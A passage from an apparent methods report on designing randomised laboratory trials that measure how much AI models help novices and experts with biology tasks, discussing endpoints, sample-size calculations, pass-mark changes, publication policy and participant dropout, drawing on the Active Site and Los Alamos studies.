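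Critics also argue that trials with novices give a late warning. Experts can spot an AI model's mistakes and ask better questions, so they may benefit from a new model well before novices do. A company that waited for novices to succeed could miss this earlier benefit to experts. The argument is reasonable, but the lag may be shrinking. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models have become better at handling poor prompts, which suggests that users now need less expertise to get good advice.

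No published laboratory trial seems to have tested how much AI helps experts yet. In their September 2026 review, Chan and colleagues discuss laboratory work by novices and written tests of experts, but no such trial. They mention junior researchers who did gene-editing experiments with help from an AI system. This is encouraging evidence that trained people can use such help, but the review describes no comparison group.

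The closest study of experts is probably *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026). Spatial biologists study how cells and molecules are arranged in tissue. Ten of them, mostly doctoral researchers, used an AI system called Claude Science to analyse their own data. They worked on different problems and did no laboratory work for the study. There was no comparison arm, so the study cannot measure uplift. All ten already used AI in their work, so experts like these might refuse to go without it, as many of METR's programmers did.

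One solution is to give everyone AI and randomise which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot outside biology in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a program run faster. Some used Claude Opus 4.6 and others the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. This design measures how much more the newer model helps than the older one, but not how much either helps compared with internet access alone, so it could miss a danger that the older model had already created.

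The best group to add next may be people with a biology degree and some laboratory experience. They are easier to recruit than senior specialists, and enough of them might finish for a trial to detect a difference. Chan and colleagues also expect them to benefit more from AI than novices would. Researchers could recruit them alongside novices and randomise within each group, so that both arms had the same mix of experience.

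The next step would be to study small teams. A trial could pair a trained biologist with someone who has business experience, and test whether AI makes up for the skills that neither has. For the same number of projects, it would need twice as many people as a trial of individuals.

### How much training in AI use is enough?

Active Site's four-hour AI course taught participants to write prompts, upload images and documents, and guard against false answers. It used general examples, not the trial's own tasks. But about 40% of the AI arm had no recorded image uploads, so teaching a feature once doesn't ensure that people will use it.

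A determined attacker could practise for months, so a trial with briefly trained participants may understate what an attacker could achieve. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people confuse present skill with future skill. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how well people will use it after a few years of practice, but most trials measure how well they use it now.

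In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information, so safeguards probably don't explain much of the gap between models working alone and novices using them. Whether training would close the gap is less clear. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that people with more AI experience gained more from AI in cell culture (P = 0.12). But their trial could easily have missed such a difference, and casual experience with chatbots may not teach people how to use them in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest stronger and more frequent training.

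To deal with differences in AI skill, interviewees suggested testing people and admitting only those who pass, giving everyone a course, or balancing the arms by previous experience. Admitting only skilled users makes sense for estimating what a capable attacker could do, but the result is then less informative about novices in general.

The timing of the course also affects what the trial measures. Active Site trained everyone before random assignment, so the arms started with the same preparation, but people in the internet-only arm learned to use a tool they then had to avoid. If researchers train only the AI arm, they measure the combined effect of AI and training. They should then give the other arm an equally long course in finding and checking information online, or some of the difference could come from the extra teaching.

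A future trial could test whether four hours of training is too little by randomly assigning half of the AI arm to a four-hour course and the other half to a 40-hour course with weekly coaching. In the longer course, participants would also practice on failed experiments, learning to photograph a problem, describe what they had done and ask the AI for several possible causes. If both halves did equally well, researchers could have more confidence in trials with short courses. If the 40-hour group did much better, results like Active Site's would be a poor guide to what a determined user could do.

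### Ethics review, biosafety and publication

A long laboratory trial needs ethics and biosafety approval, and it also needs someone to consider whether it could help an attacker, either by training a participant or by publishing useful details. Ordinary ethics review in the United States is poorly suited to this question because, under federal rules, boards are not supposed to weigh the long-range effects of applying a study's findings.

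Active Site's advisory board, which authorised publication, also advised on the trial's design. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that made the tested models. Hong and colleagues say funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, and the researchers had registered the main outcome in advance. But a board that decides on publication would be more credible without members who represent AI companies.

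Participants completed safety training online and in person before starting work. The trial's published entry requirements covered age, availability, English, inexperience and willingness to follow the rules, but did not include a background check. Leaving it out seems reasonable for novices working on separate, harmless tasks. The case for checks would be stronger in a trial that gave trained biologists an AI model without safeguards, because even if their project were harmless, they could ask the model about other things.

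Researchers also need to decide how much to publish. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that researchers can release different levels of detail to different audiences. The public might get the success rates, hours worked and a general description of the project, while approved researchers also get the conversations with the AI models. Approved researchers need this access because some findings depend on it. Rodriguez and colleagues had to read the conversations and laboratory notebooks in Active Site's data to discover how often participants had followed unworkable plans.

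The advisory board should agree on a minimum public report before anyone knows the results. If it decides afterwards, the trials it has most reason to withhold will be those that find a large effect. Trials that find little or no effect would still be published, so the public record would make AI look safer than it is. Publishing the success rate in each arm would reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker, so a board could commit in advance to publishing at least that.

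## What should count as success, and how many participants does that require?

Whether participants finish the project is the endpoint closest to what biosecurity officials want to know. But if few people finish, a trial needs hundreds of participants in each arm to show a difference. Measuring milestones can require fewer people, but reaching them is weaker evidence of danger. In Active Site's eight-week trial, the AI arm did no better at completing the three core tasks, yet it was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

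### What each endpoint can miss

| Endpoint | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the project | Whether a participant meets the final pass mark | Progress by people who fall short |
| Milestones | Whether a participant achieves a stated partial result | Failure at a later stage |
| Time to completion | How long a participant takes to meet the pass mark | Differences among people who never finish |
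| Furthest step reached | How far a participant gets along a fixed sequence | How much harder or more important some steps are than others |
| Expert grades for a written plan | How workable specialists think the plan is | Whether its author could carry it out |

An advantage of expert grading is that even poor plans get a score. But Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that there is a large gap between describing a dangerous project and carrying it out, especially for people without expertise. The same gap limits computer-based tests, such as the Scale AI and SecureBio study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in which novices were more accurate with AI.

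Graders should also not know which arm produced a plan. This may be hard because experts might recognise a chatbot's prose. Staff could rewrite every plan in a standard format, but they might remove signs that its author was confused. Laboratory trials can avoid much of this problem by using instruments to measure the product.

### How the endpoint changed the eight-week trial's result

Hong and colleagues recorded several endpoints for the same 153 people. The percentages below are shares of everyone assigned to each arm.

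| Endpoint | Internet-only arm | AI arm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | Primary, preregistered |
| Cell culture milestone | 64.5% | 75.3% | Preregistered |
| DNA assembly milestone | 23.7% | 28.6% | Preregistered |
| Virus production milestone | 13.2% | 13.0% | Preregistered |
| RNA measurement milestone | 9.2% | 18.2% | Preregistered |
| Average days to success in cell culture | 39.3 | 33.3 | Exploratory, planned before the researchers knew who was in which arm |
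| Steps on which the arm was ahead | 1 of 22 | 21 of 22 | Exploratory |

None of the four milestone differences is statistically significant. DNA assembly shows how a milestone can mislead. Participants reached the milestone by producing one nearly correct piece of DNA, but they needed two fully correct pieces to finish the task. In the AI arm, 22 people reached the milestone and 12 finished, compared with 18 and 14 in the internet-only arm. If the trial had ended at the milestone, the AI arm would have had a small lead on the only task where it finished behind. Luck could easily explain the reversal, but a milestone is only useful if people who reach it finish at similar rates in both arms.

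The virus production milestone had a different flaw. Ten people in the AI arm met it, but 14 met the final pass mark, so at least four passed without reaching what should have been a halfway point. This probably happened because the researchers lowered the final pass mark but not the bar for the milestone, which was an earlier quality check. They did use a lower bar for that check when they counted the 22 steps.

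The six-day advantage in cell culture is an average over everyone in each arm, with a 95% interval of one to 11 days. The same data show a 14-day advantage when measured by how long it took half of each arm to succeed, which was 31 days with AI and 45 days with the internet only. Both figures are correct, which is a good reason to choose the measure before the trial. The researchers also compared times for the other four tasks and for the core tasks together. If AI made no difference and those six results were independent, there would be about a one in nine chance that at least one looked as strong as the cell culture result.

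Measuring how long participants took did not make the primary endpoint more informative, because so few completed all three core tasks that the averages were 51.9 days without AI and 52.0 with it, out of a possible 53. Times for a single task are also hard to interpret because participants worked on several at once. For example, someone could finish cell culture quickly because they had put off DNA assembly.

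The lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each step were a separate coin toss, luck would put the AI arm ahead on at least 21 of them about once in 180,000 trials. But the steps overlap, so a few capable people can put their arm ahead on many of them. The 22 steps also come from only four tasks. If the results for all the steps in a task rose or fell together, luck alone would put the AI arm ahead on all four one time in 16.

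The total also depends on how the researchers divide the work into steps. Active Site gives the result as 16 of 17 steps in its public summary. Some steps are also weak evidence of progress. Participants self-reported starting a task, and Rodriguez and colleagues later found that many people credited with requesting the correct materials for DNA assembly then used the wrong ones.

### Pooled and ordinal models

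Because few people finished some of the tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five in one model. They assumed that AI's effects on the tasks were similar but not identical, and used the data to estimate how similar they were. The model moves the noisiest estimates furthest towards the average. Analysing each task separately would have left every estimate noisy, and AI is unlikely to have had the same effect on all of them. The model also allows for differences in skill between participants, since someone who succeeds at one task is more likely to succeed at another.

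Under the model, AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.42. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model is right. The probability that AI helps at all is about 86% under the same model.

For the three core tasks together, the statistical model gives a risk ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, while the actual counts give 0.79. The model's estimate is above 1 because it also uses other results, including the warm-up and RNA measurement, where the AI arm did better.

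Moving each task's estimate towards the others is reasonable if the tasks are alike, but DNA assembly may be an exception because the models gave wrong advice about it. If AI was less useful for DNA assembly, this adjustment would overstate how much it helped there. That error matters because nobody can complete the core tasks without DNA assembly.

The pooled result also deserves less weight because the analysis was post-hoc, meaning the researchers devised it after seeing the data. They compared four versions of the model and chose the one that best predicted results left out of the calculation, which is better than choosing the one with the most striking result. The other versions gave similar pooled estimates. But researchers who see a disappointing main result can try many analyses, and readers can't know which ones they would have reported if the data had been different. Experts interviewed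 by Paskov and colleagues considered post-hoc analysis a useful complement to a good design but not a substitute for one. The 1.42 estimate is best treated as a prediction for the next trial to test.

Hong and colleagues used an ordinal model to analyse the furthest step each person reached. The model uses the order of the steps without assuming that they are equally difficult, since one step might take an hour and another a month. For each task, it estimates a single odds ratio, which describes how much AI raises the odds of getting beyond any given step. The probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks.

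The ordinal model uses information from everyone who made some progress, so it can detect effects that a count of finishers would miss. But it assumes that AI changes the odds by the same factor at every step, which fits DNA assembly poorly because the AI arm was ahead at every step except the last. If AI mainly helps people start, the model will overestimate how much it helps them finish.

### Why rare success hides an effect

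If two more people in the AI arm had completed the core tasks, that arm's success rate would have been 7.8%, compared with 6.6% in the other arm. Active Site acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. When so few participants succeed (a floor effect), even a helpful tool may produce too few extra successes to distinguish from luck.

In their planning simulations, the researchers assumed that 58.5% of participants without AI would succeed at DNA assembly and 42% at virus production. The actual rates were 18% and 12%.

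A task can also be too easy to show much uplift. On the warm-up, 78% of the internet-only arm succeeded, so even if everyone in the AI arm had succeeded, the risk ratio would have been only about 1.3.

### Calculating the number of participants

Before a trial, researchers can estimate how many people they need from the success rate they expect without AI, p₁, and the rate with AI that they want to be able to detect, p₂. A common formula for the number of people in each arm, n, is:

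n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value of z_α depends on how often the researchers are willing to report an improvement when none exists. It is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test, which looks only for improvement. The value of z_β depends on the statistical power they want, and it is 1.282 for 90% power. The square of their sum is about 8.56.

The terms in square brackets measure how much luck affects the two success rates. The bottom of the fraction is the square of the difference between the rates, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

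Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The terms in brackets come to 0.393, and the difference squared is 0.0467. Multiplying 8.56 by 0.393 and dividing by 0.0467 gives about 72 people per arm, close to the researchers' figure of 75. They aimed to enrol 160 people in all to allow for dropout.

The actual rate without AI was 6.6%. Detecting a doubling to 13.2% would require about 350 people per arm, by the same formula. The table gives sample sizes for other cases.

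| Success without AI | Success with AI | Why this case matters | People per arm, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | The trial's planning assumption | 72 |
| 12% | 27% | Median forecast before the results | 115 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | A doubling from the actual rate | 350 |
| 6.6% | 21.6% | A gain of 15 percentage points | 90 |
| 5% | 25% | A fivefold rise | 50 |
| 1% | 2% | A doubling on a much harder project | 2,500 |

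These figures are approximate, especially when success is rare. The exact test that the eight-week trial used would require somewhat more people. A two-sided 5% test, which could also detect whether AI made people perform worse, would require about 23% more people than these figures.

At the eight-week trial's cost of $12,400 per participant, a 700-person trial would cost about $8.7 million. If half of the original budget was a fixed cost, the larger trial would cost about $5.3 million. Either sum is large for one laboratory study, and the organisers would also need room for more than four times as many people as the original trial had.

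The eight-week trial therefore had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling, as Hong and colleagues calculated after seeing the results. From a starting success rate of 6.6%, doubling the odds would raise the rate to about 12%, and tripling them to about 17%.

But a trial of the same size could answer some important questions. If 6.6% of participants again succeeded without AI, 76 people per arm would give about 86% power to detect a gain of 15 percentage points, which METR gives as an example. About 50 people per arm would be enough to detect the rise from 5% to 25% that the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues linked to a higher risk of an outbreak. Whether 150 people are enough depends on how large an effect would have to be to change a decision.

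A company may instead want to show that AI does not help much. Failing to find an effect doesn't show this, because the trial may have been too small. The researchers need to choose the largest gain they would tolerate and recruit enough people to rule out anything bigger. With the same error rate and power as before, and a true success rate of 6.6% in both arms, a trial needs about 47 people per arm to rule out a gain of 15 percentage points and about 420 per arm to rule out a gain of five.

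A more common endpoint can greatly reduce how many people a trial needs. Suppose AI multiplies the success rate by 1.4. If 55% of people succeed without AI, as in cell culture, a trial needs about 75 people per arm to detect the rise to 77%. If only 6.6% succeed without AI, it needs about 1,800 per arm. This is the main statistical argument for using milestones, but it assumes AI has the same proportional effect on the milestone as on the whole project.

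### Changing a pass mark after the trial starts

Preregistration limits how far researchers can redefine success during a trial, which matters more when the trial is long. A long trial gives them more time to discover that a task is too hard or a measurement doesn't work, more outcomes to choose from, and more reason to rescue a disappointing result. A team can fix a failed afternoon study and run it again the following week, but it usually can't do that with a trial that took eight weeks and cost $1.9 million.

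The eight-week trial shows why success criteria still need some flexibility. Hong and colleagues relaxed the warm-up on the second day; otherwise, many participants would have spent more of the trial measuring liquids. Before anyone had submitted a sample for DNA assembly, they also reduced the amount of DNA required, because the supplied kit could not produce the original amount.

The later cut to the virus production pass mark needs more scrutiny. The researchers made it before learning who was in which arm, and based the new mark on what their own staff could achieve. But the cut changes what success means, because a participant can now pass by producing a fifth of the virus originally required. Publishing the success rates under both marks lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on the change.

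Before a trial starts, the researchers could also register a lower pass mark to use if the original proves too hard. The rule could be that a committee will switch to the lower mark if fewer than 10% of all participants have reached a milestone by week 4. The committee would see only the success rate for all arms combined, so it could not favour one arm.

Researchers could use the same combined rate to decide whether to recruit more people. This would have been difficult in the eight-week trial because all 153 participants entered in one batch. A trial that enrols people in groups could expand before the last group starts, though later groups might use newer AI models.

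### The Los Alamos pilot and the case for many measurements

Romero-Severson and colleagues think researchers should not build these studies around a single statistical test. In their Los Alamos pilot, the AI arm used OpenAI's o1 model. Participants had to get harmless bacteria to make a harmless protein, and a laboratory test showed whether they succeeded.

| Endpoint | Internet-only arm (5 people) | AI arm (5 people) |
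|---|---|---|
| Passed the first day on the first attempt | 4 | 5 |
| Passed all three days on the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Passed all three days within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 2 | 3 |

The AI arm led by two people on one of these endpoints and by one person on each of the others. Even the two-person lead is weak evidence, because if AI made no difference, chance would produce a lead at least that large about 26% of the time. With five people per arm, the AI arm would have needed at least four more successes than the internet-only arm to reach statistical significance on a one-sided 5% test.

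Watching people work showed the researchers problems that a pass or fail score would not have recorded. In early trial runs, they used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none, and volunteers found it distracting. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to solve the problem, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

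Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a formal test does not make sense because people's ability and motivation vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They would rather collect several objective measurements at each stage, including the number and type of mistakes, along with notes on how people use the AI. They also think regulators and developers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot from the University of Virginia, supports this view and calls for larger laboratory studies that measure more than whether people succeed.

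Variation between people is a reason to run a larger randomised trial, because random assignment spreads the variation across both arms. But the argument for detailed measurement is convincing when a study is small. Detailed measurements of ten people can reveal a problem that the researchers had not thought to look for, even though ten people are too few to show how much AI helps.

The team also recommends dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. The pilot did not do this, and on the first attempt only four of the ten people reached the third day. All four passed, so the pilot could not show whether AI helps with that day's work.

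Segments also avoid an unfair comparison. On the second day of the first attempt, one of four people passed without AI and three of five passed with it. But the four had already passed the first day, so they were no longer a full randomly assigned group. If AI helps weaker participants pass the early stages, more of them will reach the later stages in the AI arm, and AI will look less useful there than it is. Giving everyone fresh materials for each segment solves this, as long as people don't give up altogether.

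Another of the pilot's recommendations seems to conflict with the lesson of the eight-week trial. Romero-Severson and colleagues want a procedure that almost nobody can complete without AI, and suggest making it harder with tight time limits or mislabelled samples. This is good advice if AI adds many percentage points to the success rate, because detecting a rise from 5% to 25% takes about 50 people per arm, while a rise from 40% to 60% takes about 100. If AI instead multiplies a small chance of success, the advice is bad, because detecting a doubling from 5% takes about 470 people per arm, while a doubling from 40% takes about 21.

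Their sample-size rule is harder to defend. They suggest dividing one by the chance that an attacker would stop using the AI after a failure, so a 1% chance would call for about 100 people in the AI arm. They reason that researchers want to detect successful uplift that happens about 1% of the time. But the chance that an attacker gives up is different from the chance that AI makes someone succeed. And if 1% of AI users succeed, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one success. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 people, and one success still wouldn't show that the AI had caused it.

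### Why one endpoint should still come first

Measuring many outcomes makes a false positive more likely. If AI had no effect, a trial that ran 22 independent tests at the 5% level would have a 68% chance of finding at least one "significant" benefit. The chance is lower when the outcomes overlap, as the 22 steps did, but it is still well above 5%.

Researchers with five equally important endpoints can test each one at a stricter 1% significance level, which keeps the overall chance of a false positive to at most 5%. To keep 90% power on each endpoint, they would then need about 52% more participants. Alternatively, they can name one primary endpoint and treat the rest as supporting evidence, which requires no extra participants.

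Having many endpoints also makes the result harder to act on. The forecasters' estimate of outbreak risk was about people completing all three core tasks, so it would not apply to a fivefold rise in the number who order materials, most of whom might fail at the next step. If a company has not decided in advance which outcome would make it strengthen its safeguards, the company and its critics can each cite whichever endpoint supports their position.

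Some decisions do require a yes or no, despite what Romero-Severson and colleagues say about regulators and developers. Anthropic, for example, had to decide whether to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. Righetti writes in his post for METR that policymakers want clean answers but real evidence is usually messier. He recommends that companies think ahead about which results would trigger safeguards, and build those safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Some researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended measuring performance on parts of a task as well as the whole, and one advised estimating the size of an effect instead of only testing its direction. A trial can follow both suggestions and still have one primary endpoint.

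The best primary endpoint for a long trial is probably the latest stage that a reasonable share of the comparison arm can reach. The hypothetical 24-week enzyme project has 75 people in each arm and a final goal of three consecutive good batches. If 5% would reach that goal without AI, the trial could reliably detect only a rise to at least about 20%, which is four times the starting rate. If 40% would make one good batch without AI, it could detect a rise to about 63%, which is 1.6 times the starting rate. The researchers could make one good batch the primary endpoint and still report how many people produced three in a row. They would need a larger pilot to check the 40% figure, and would have to explain before the trial why someone who can make one good batch could probably make more.

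## What happens when participants drop out or attend less?

Random assignment makes the arms of a trial comparable at the start, but they may not stay comparable if people leave partway through or stop turning up. In Active Site's eight-week trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. The two arms lost almost equal numbers, so the effect on comparability was probably small. Still, the AI arm's lead in cell culture could have been anywhere from 0.4 to 28 percentage points, depending on how the absent people would have done. A six-month trial would probably lose more people.

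### Why leaving can bias the comparison

Attrition means participants dropping out or attending less after random assignment. If people leave because they are moving house, the groups shrink but stay similar on average. Attrition can bias the comparison when having or lacking AI affects who leaves. A chatbot's wrong answers might frustrate people until they quit. People without a chatbot might get bored or, like some of METR's programmers, resent having to work without one.

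Suppose each arm starts with 50 strong participants and 50 weak ones. Among those who stay, 80% of the strong participants and 20% of the weak ones succeed, with or without AI. In the internet-only arm, 20 weak participants leave out of frustration, and in the AI arm, 20 strong participants leave out of boredom.

| | Internet-only arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Strong people who stay | 50 | 30 |
| Weak people who stay | 30 | 50 |
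| Successes | 46 | 34 |
| Success rate among people who stay | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| Success rate among everyone assigned | 46% | 34% |

If the researchers compare only the people who stayed, AI seems to lower success by 15 points, although it made nobody's work worse. They would not spot the problem by counting leavers, because 20 people left each arm. The 12-point gap among everyone assigned is a real effect of giving this group AI, but it arose because strong participants left, which reduced the number who finished.

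Even in short experiments, AI affects who stays. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four persuasion studies that each lost 5% of participants or fewer. In two of them, people in the AI and control arms were less likely to drop out than people who talked to a human persuader. In one experiment in *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, dropout was instead higher in one AI arm. Twenty-six people dropped out of that experiment, eight of them after the AI system failed to produce its first message. Excluding such failures, that arm lost 3.7% of its participants, compared with about 1% in each of the other two groups.

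AI may also change how readily people give up. In an experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people in the AI arm skipped 6% of test questions, compared with 1% in the comparison arm. People lose much less by skipping a question than by abandoning a project, so this is only a hint about what would happen over months.

### Who stopped attending the eight-week trial?

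Hong and colleagues counted participants as attending if they were present for at least three hours and 36 minutes of a four-hour session. To meet the attendance rule, a participant had to attend at least 35 of the 39 sessions or pass all five tasks before the trial ended. In the AI arm, 64 of 77 people (83%) met the rule, compared with 64 of 76 (84%) in the internet-only arm.

Two people in the AI arm withdrew within 48 hours without ever using the AI tools, so bad advice from the AI can't have driven them away. Most of the others who fell short of the attendance rule probably still did a good deal of work, since the trial's average attendance figures imply that the 25 people who fell short averaged roughly 27 sessions each.

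The people who met the rule looked similar in both arms. On the 30-point survey of biology experience, they averaged 4.3 in the arm without AI and 4.6 in the arm with it. Their confidence in their own abilities averaged 3.8 and 3.9 out of 5, although they answered that survey in session 5, after they knew which arm they were in. These similarities are reassuring, but the two groups may still have differed in how likely they were to keep going after a failure.

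### Counting everyone or only those who attended

An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone by assigned group, whether or not they stayed. A per-protocol analysis compares only people who followed the protocol closely enough, which in this trial meant meeting the attendance rule. The bottom row of the table is the first row minus the second.

| Success at cell culture | Internet-only arm | AI arm | Difference | P value |
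|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 13.6 points | 0.059 |
| People who met the attendance rule | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 17.2 points | 0.025 |
| People who did not | 2 of 12 (16.7%) | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | −1.3 points | — |

The per-protocol result is statistically significant and the intention-to-treat result is not, but the per-protocol result is weaker evidence that AI caused the difference. Random assignment made the original groups of 77 and 76 people comparable, but the two groups of 64 may not be, because who ended up in them depended partly on how people reacted to eight weeks of work.

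Success can also affect attendance. People whose cells keep dying may stop coming. If AI kept more cells alive, it might also have kept some less determined people coming, while similar people in the internet-only arm dropped out. The attenders in the AI arm would then be less determined, on average, than those in the internet-only arm. Passing all five tasks also counted as good attendance, so some people could qualify by succeeding. This can have affected at most nine people, because only nine completed the three core tasks.

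Hong and colleagues chose intention-to-treat as their main analysis before they knew who was in which arm. Reporting the P value of 0.025 from a different analysis as the trial's finding, because it is below 0.05, would defeat the purpose of choosing in advance.

The per-protocol result is still useful, because a determined attacker probably resembles someone who came almost every day more than someone who stopped coming. If AI did not affect who kept coming, 17 points is a fair estimate of how much it helped them. That assumption is plausible because attendance was nearly equal in the two groups, but the earlier example shows that groups with equal attendance can still differ in who stayed.

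For pass-or-fail tasks, Hong and colleagues counted people who left without succeeding as failures. This makes sense for people who gave up, since an attacker who gives up has also failed, but less sense for those who fell ill or had to go back to university.

Other endpoints have no such obvious rule. Only 127 people took the reasoning test at the end, and seven of the 76 people in the internet-only arm have no answer to the exit survey's question about AI use. In the analysis of how quickly people succeeded, the researchers stopped counting participants when they left, which assumes that they would otherwise have progressed at the same rate as those who stayed. The AI arm's six-day lead in cell culture depends on this assumption, but its 13.6-point lead does not.

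### How much could the absent people have changed?

Researchers can calculate the lowest and highest difference the trial could have shown if everyone had attended. In the AI arm, 11 people neither met the attendance rule nor succeeded at cell culture, compared with 10 in the internet-only arm.

In the worst case for AI, all ten missing participants in the group without AI would have succeeded, and none of the 11 missing from the AI group would have. The success rates would then be 52 of 76 (68.4%) without AI and 53 of 77 (68.8%) with it, a difference of 0.4 points. In the best case for AI, only the 11 missing from the AI group would have succeeded. The rates would then be 42 of 76 (55.3%) without AI and 64 of 77 (83.1%) with it, a difference of about 28 points.

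These extremes are very unlikely because they require absence to have opposite effects in the two arms. The difference would be 14.7 points if all 21 people would have succeeded, and 14.1 points if half of those in each arm would have, both close to the actual 13.6.

Some researchers work backward and calculate what results the missing participants would have needed to reverse the finding. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), a study of AI systems that lead group discussions, did this for its productivity ratings. Participants in its second study rated the AI lower than those in the first did. To reverse that, the missing answers in the second study would have had to average 5.65 on a five-point scale, which is impossible. In Active Site's cell culture task, no pattern of missing results could have put the internet-only arm ahead, although in the worst case it would have been nearly level.

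The bounds do not account for chance differences between the groups as originally assigned. Even in the worst case, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 14 points worse with AI to 15 points better.

Attrition matters much more when the outcome is rare. All nine people who completed the three core tasks met the attendance rule, so all 25 absentees count as failures on the primary endpoint. The same extreme assumptions would put the difference anywhere from 17 points worse with AI to 15 points better, a range too wide to be useful when only about 6% of people succeeded. If we assume, more realistically, that absentees would have succeeded as often as attenders in their own arm, each arm gains less than one success and the conclusion doesn't change.

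### How attrition grows in a longer trial

About 84% of Active Site's participants met the attendance rule for eight weeks. If 16% of those remaining fell below it in each further eight-week period, about 59% would still meet it after 24 weeks (0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84). The actual share could be higher if the people most likely to leave do so early, or lower if university terms and tiredness increase later losses.

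For a pass-or-fail endpoint, the width of the bounds on the difference between the arms is the share of people with unknown results in one arm plus the share in the other. In cell culture, that was 14.3 plus 13.2, or about 27 percentage points. If 41% of each arm dropped out before succeeding, the width would be more than 80 points, and the bounds would be almost useless.

Some evidence suggests that dropout slows over time. *Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits* reports an experiment that asked 1,798 people on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, to complete five online sessions. 80% of people finished when the sessions were a week apart (four weeks in total), and 50% finished when they were four weeks apart (16 weeks in total). If people had dropped out at a constant rate, 80% after four weeks would have become 41% after 16, a bit lower than the actual 50%.

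The experiment can't show whether people left because of the longer gaps or the longer total time. Either way, trials of laboratory projects should hold regular sessions close together and last no longer than the research question requires. Active Site's participants came every weekday, which may partly explain why they attended so well.

### How can researchers keep people in the trial?

Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completion, and they missed only two of the 39 sessions on average, although nobody knows how many they would have missed for less money. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes two workplace trials that could not reward people for finishing, and each lost around 25% of its participants. The paper also cites holidays and competing work as reasons for the losses.

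Experiments on pay are less encouraging. On Prolific, neither raising pay from £6 to £9 an hour nor adding a completion bonus significantly improved retention. *Impact of financial compensation on enrollment and participation* (2024), a study of a mobile-phone research project, found that people seemed to do more of the tasks as pay rose to $25, but not beyond that. Only 31% finished everything. Both studies tested small payments for undemanding online work, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a bonus worth several weeks' wages. A bonus can only help if money can solve the problem that makes people leave. It may also keep people attending after they have stopped trying, which would not save the project.

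A trial period before random assignment would remove some likely dropouts without unbalancing the arms. Active Site could have used its warm-up task this way. In a 24-week trial, for example, everyone might spend two weeks measuring liquids, and only people who attended every session would be randomly assigned. This assumes that people who leave early would otherwise have left later. It can't identify people who will quit when they learn that they won't get AI. It also limits the result to unusually reliable people, though that might be an advantage for studying determined attackers.

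Recruiting extra participants protects statistical power but doesn't remove bias from dropout. A 24-week trial planned around the success rates Active Site expected would need about 150 people per arm instead of 75 if 41% dropped out and were counted as failures. Replacing dropouts partway through would risk bias, because the researchers would be choosing participants after seeing who had quit. Researchers should randomly assign the extra participants at the start and keep dropouts in the analysis.

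Following up with people who drop out works well when the outcome exists outside the trial. Researchers can ask a business owner about profits after she stops using an AI adviser, but someone who leaves a laboratory trial doesn't continue the project at home. Researchers could still ask why the person left and pay them to return for a final practical test, but generalizing from the people who respond assumes that they resemble those who don't. At the least, researchers should record the last milestone each dropout reached and whether they left because of the work or for an outside reason.

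### Can statistics repair the loss?

Weighting gives more influence to people who stayed and resemble those who left. If ten people without a science background start and five leave, each of the remaining five counts twice. This works if those who left would have done as well as people with the same recorded traits who stayed. It fails if they left because of something nobody recorded, such as a discouraging week.

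*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) shows how hard it is to check whether people who drop out differ from those who stay. The researchers followed up people who had completed a five-week AI study about a year earlier. Those who didn't return had started the study with similar motivation and dependence on AI to those who did. But the researchers measured their main outcome, problematic AI use, only at the follow-up, so they couldn't compare the two groups on it. A long laboratory trial makes this easier because researchers can record each person's failures and milestones every week and use them in the weights that adjust for dropout.

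Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, give a lowest and highest estimate of the effect on people who would have stayed in either arm. If more people stay in one arm, the method assumes the extra people stayed only because they were in that arm. It removes that share from the top of the arm's results to get one estimate, and from the bottom instead to get the other. In the persuasion studies with uneven dropout, AI's advantage over human persuaders remained when Lee bounds were applied.

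For Active Site's cell culture task, the surplus is less than one person, so the Lee bounds run from about 16.4 to 17.7 points, compared with 0.4 to 28 under the extreme assumptions. They are so narrow because they assume that AI may persuade some people to stay or drive some away, but not both. In the earlier example with strong and weak participants, AI does both. Because 80 people stayed in each arm, nobody would be removed, and both bounds would equal the false 15-point harm, with no allowance for attrition.

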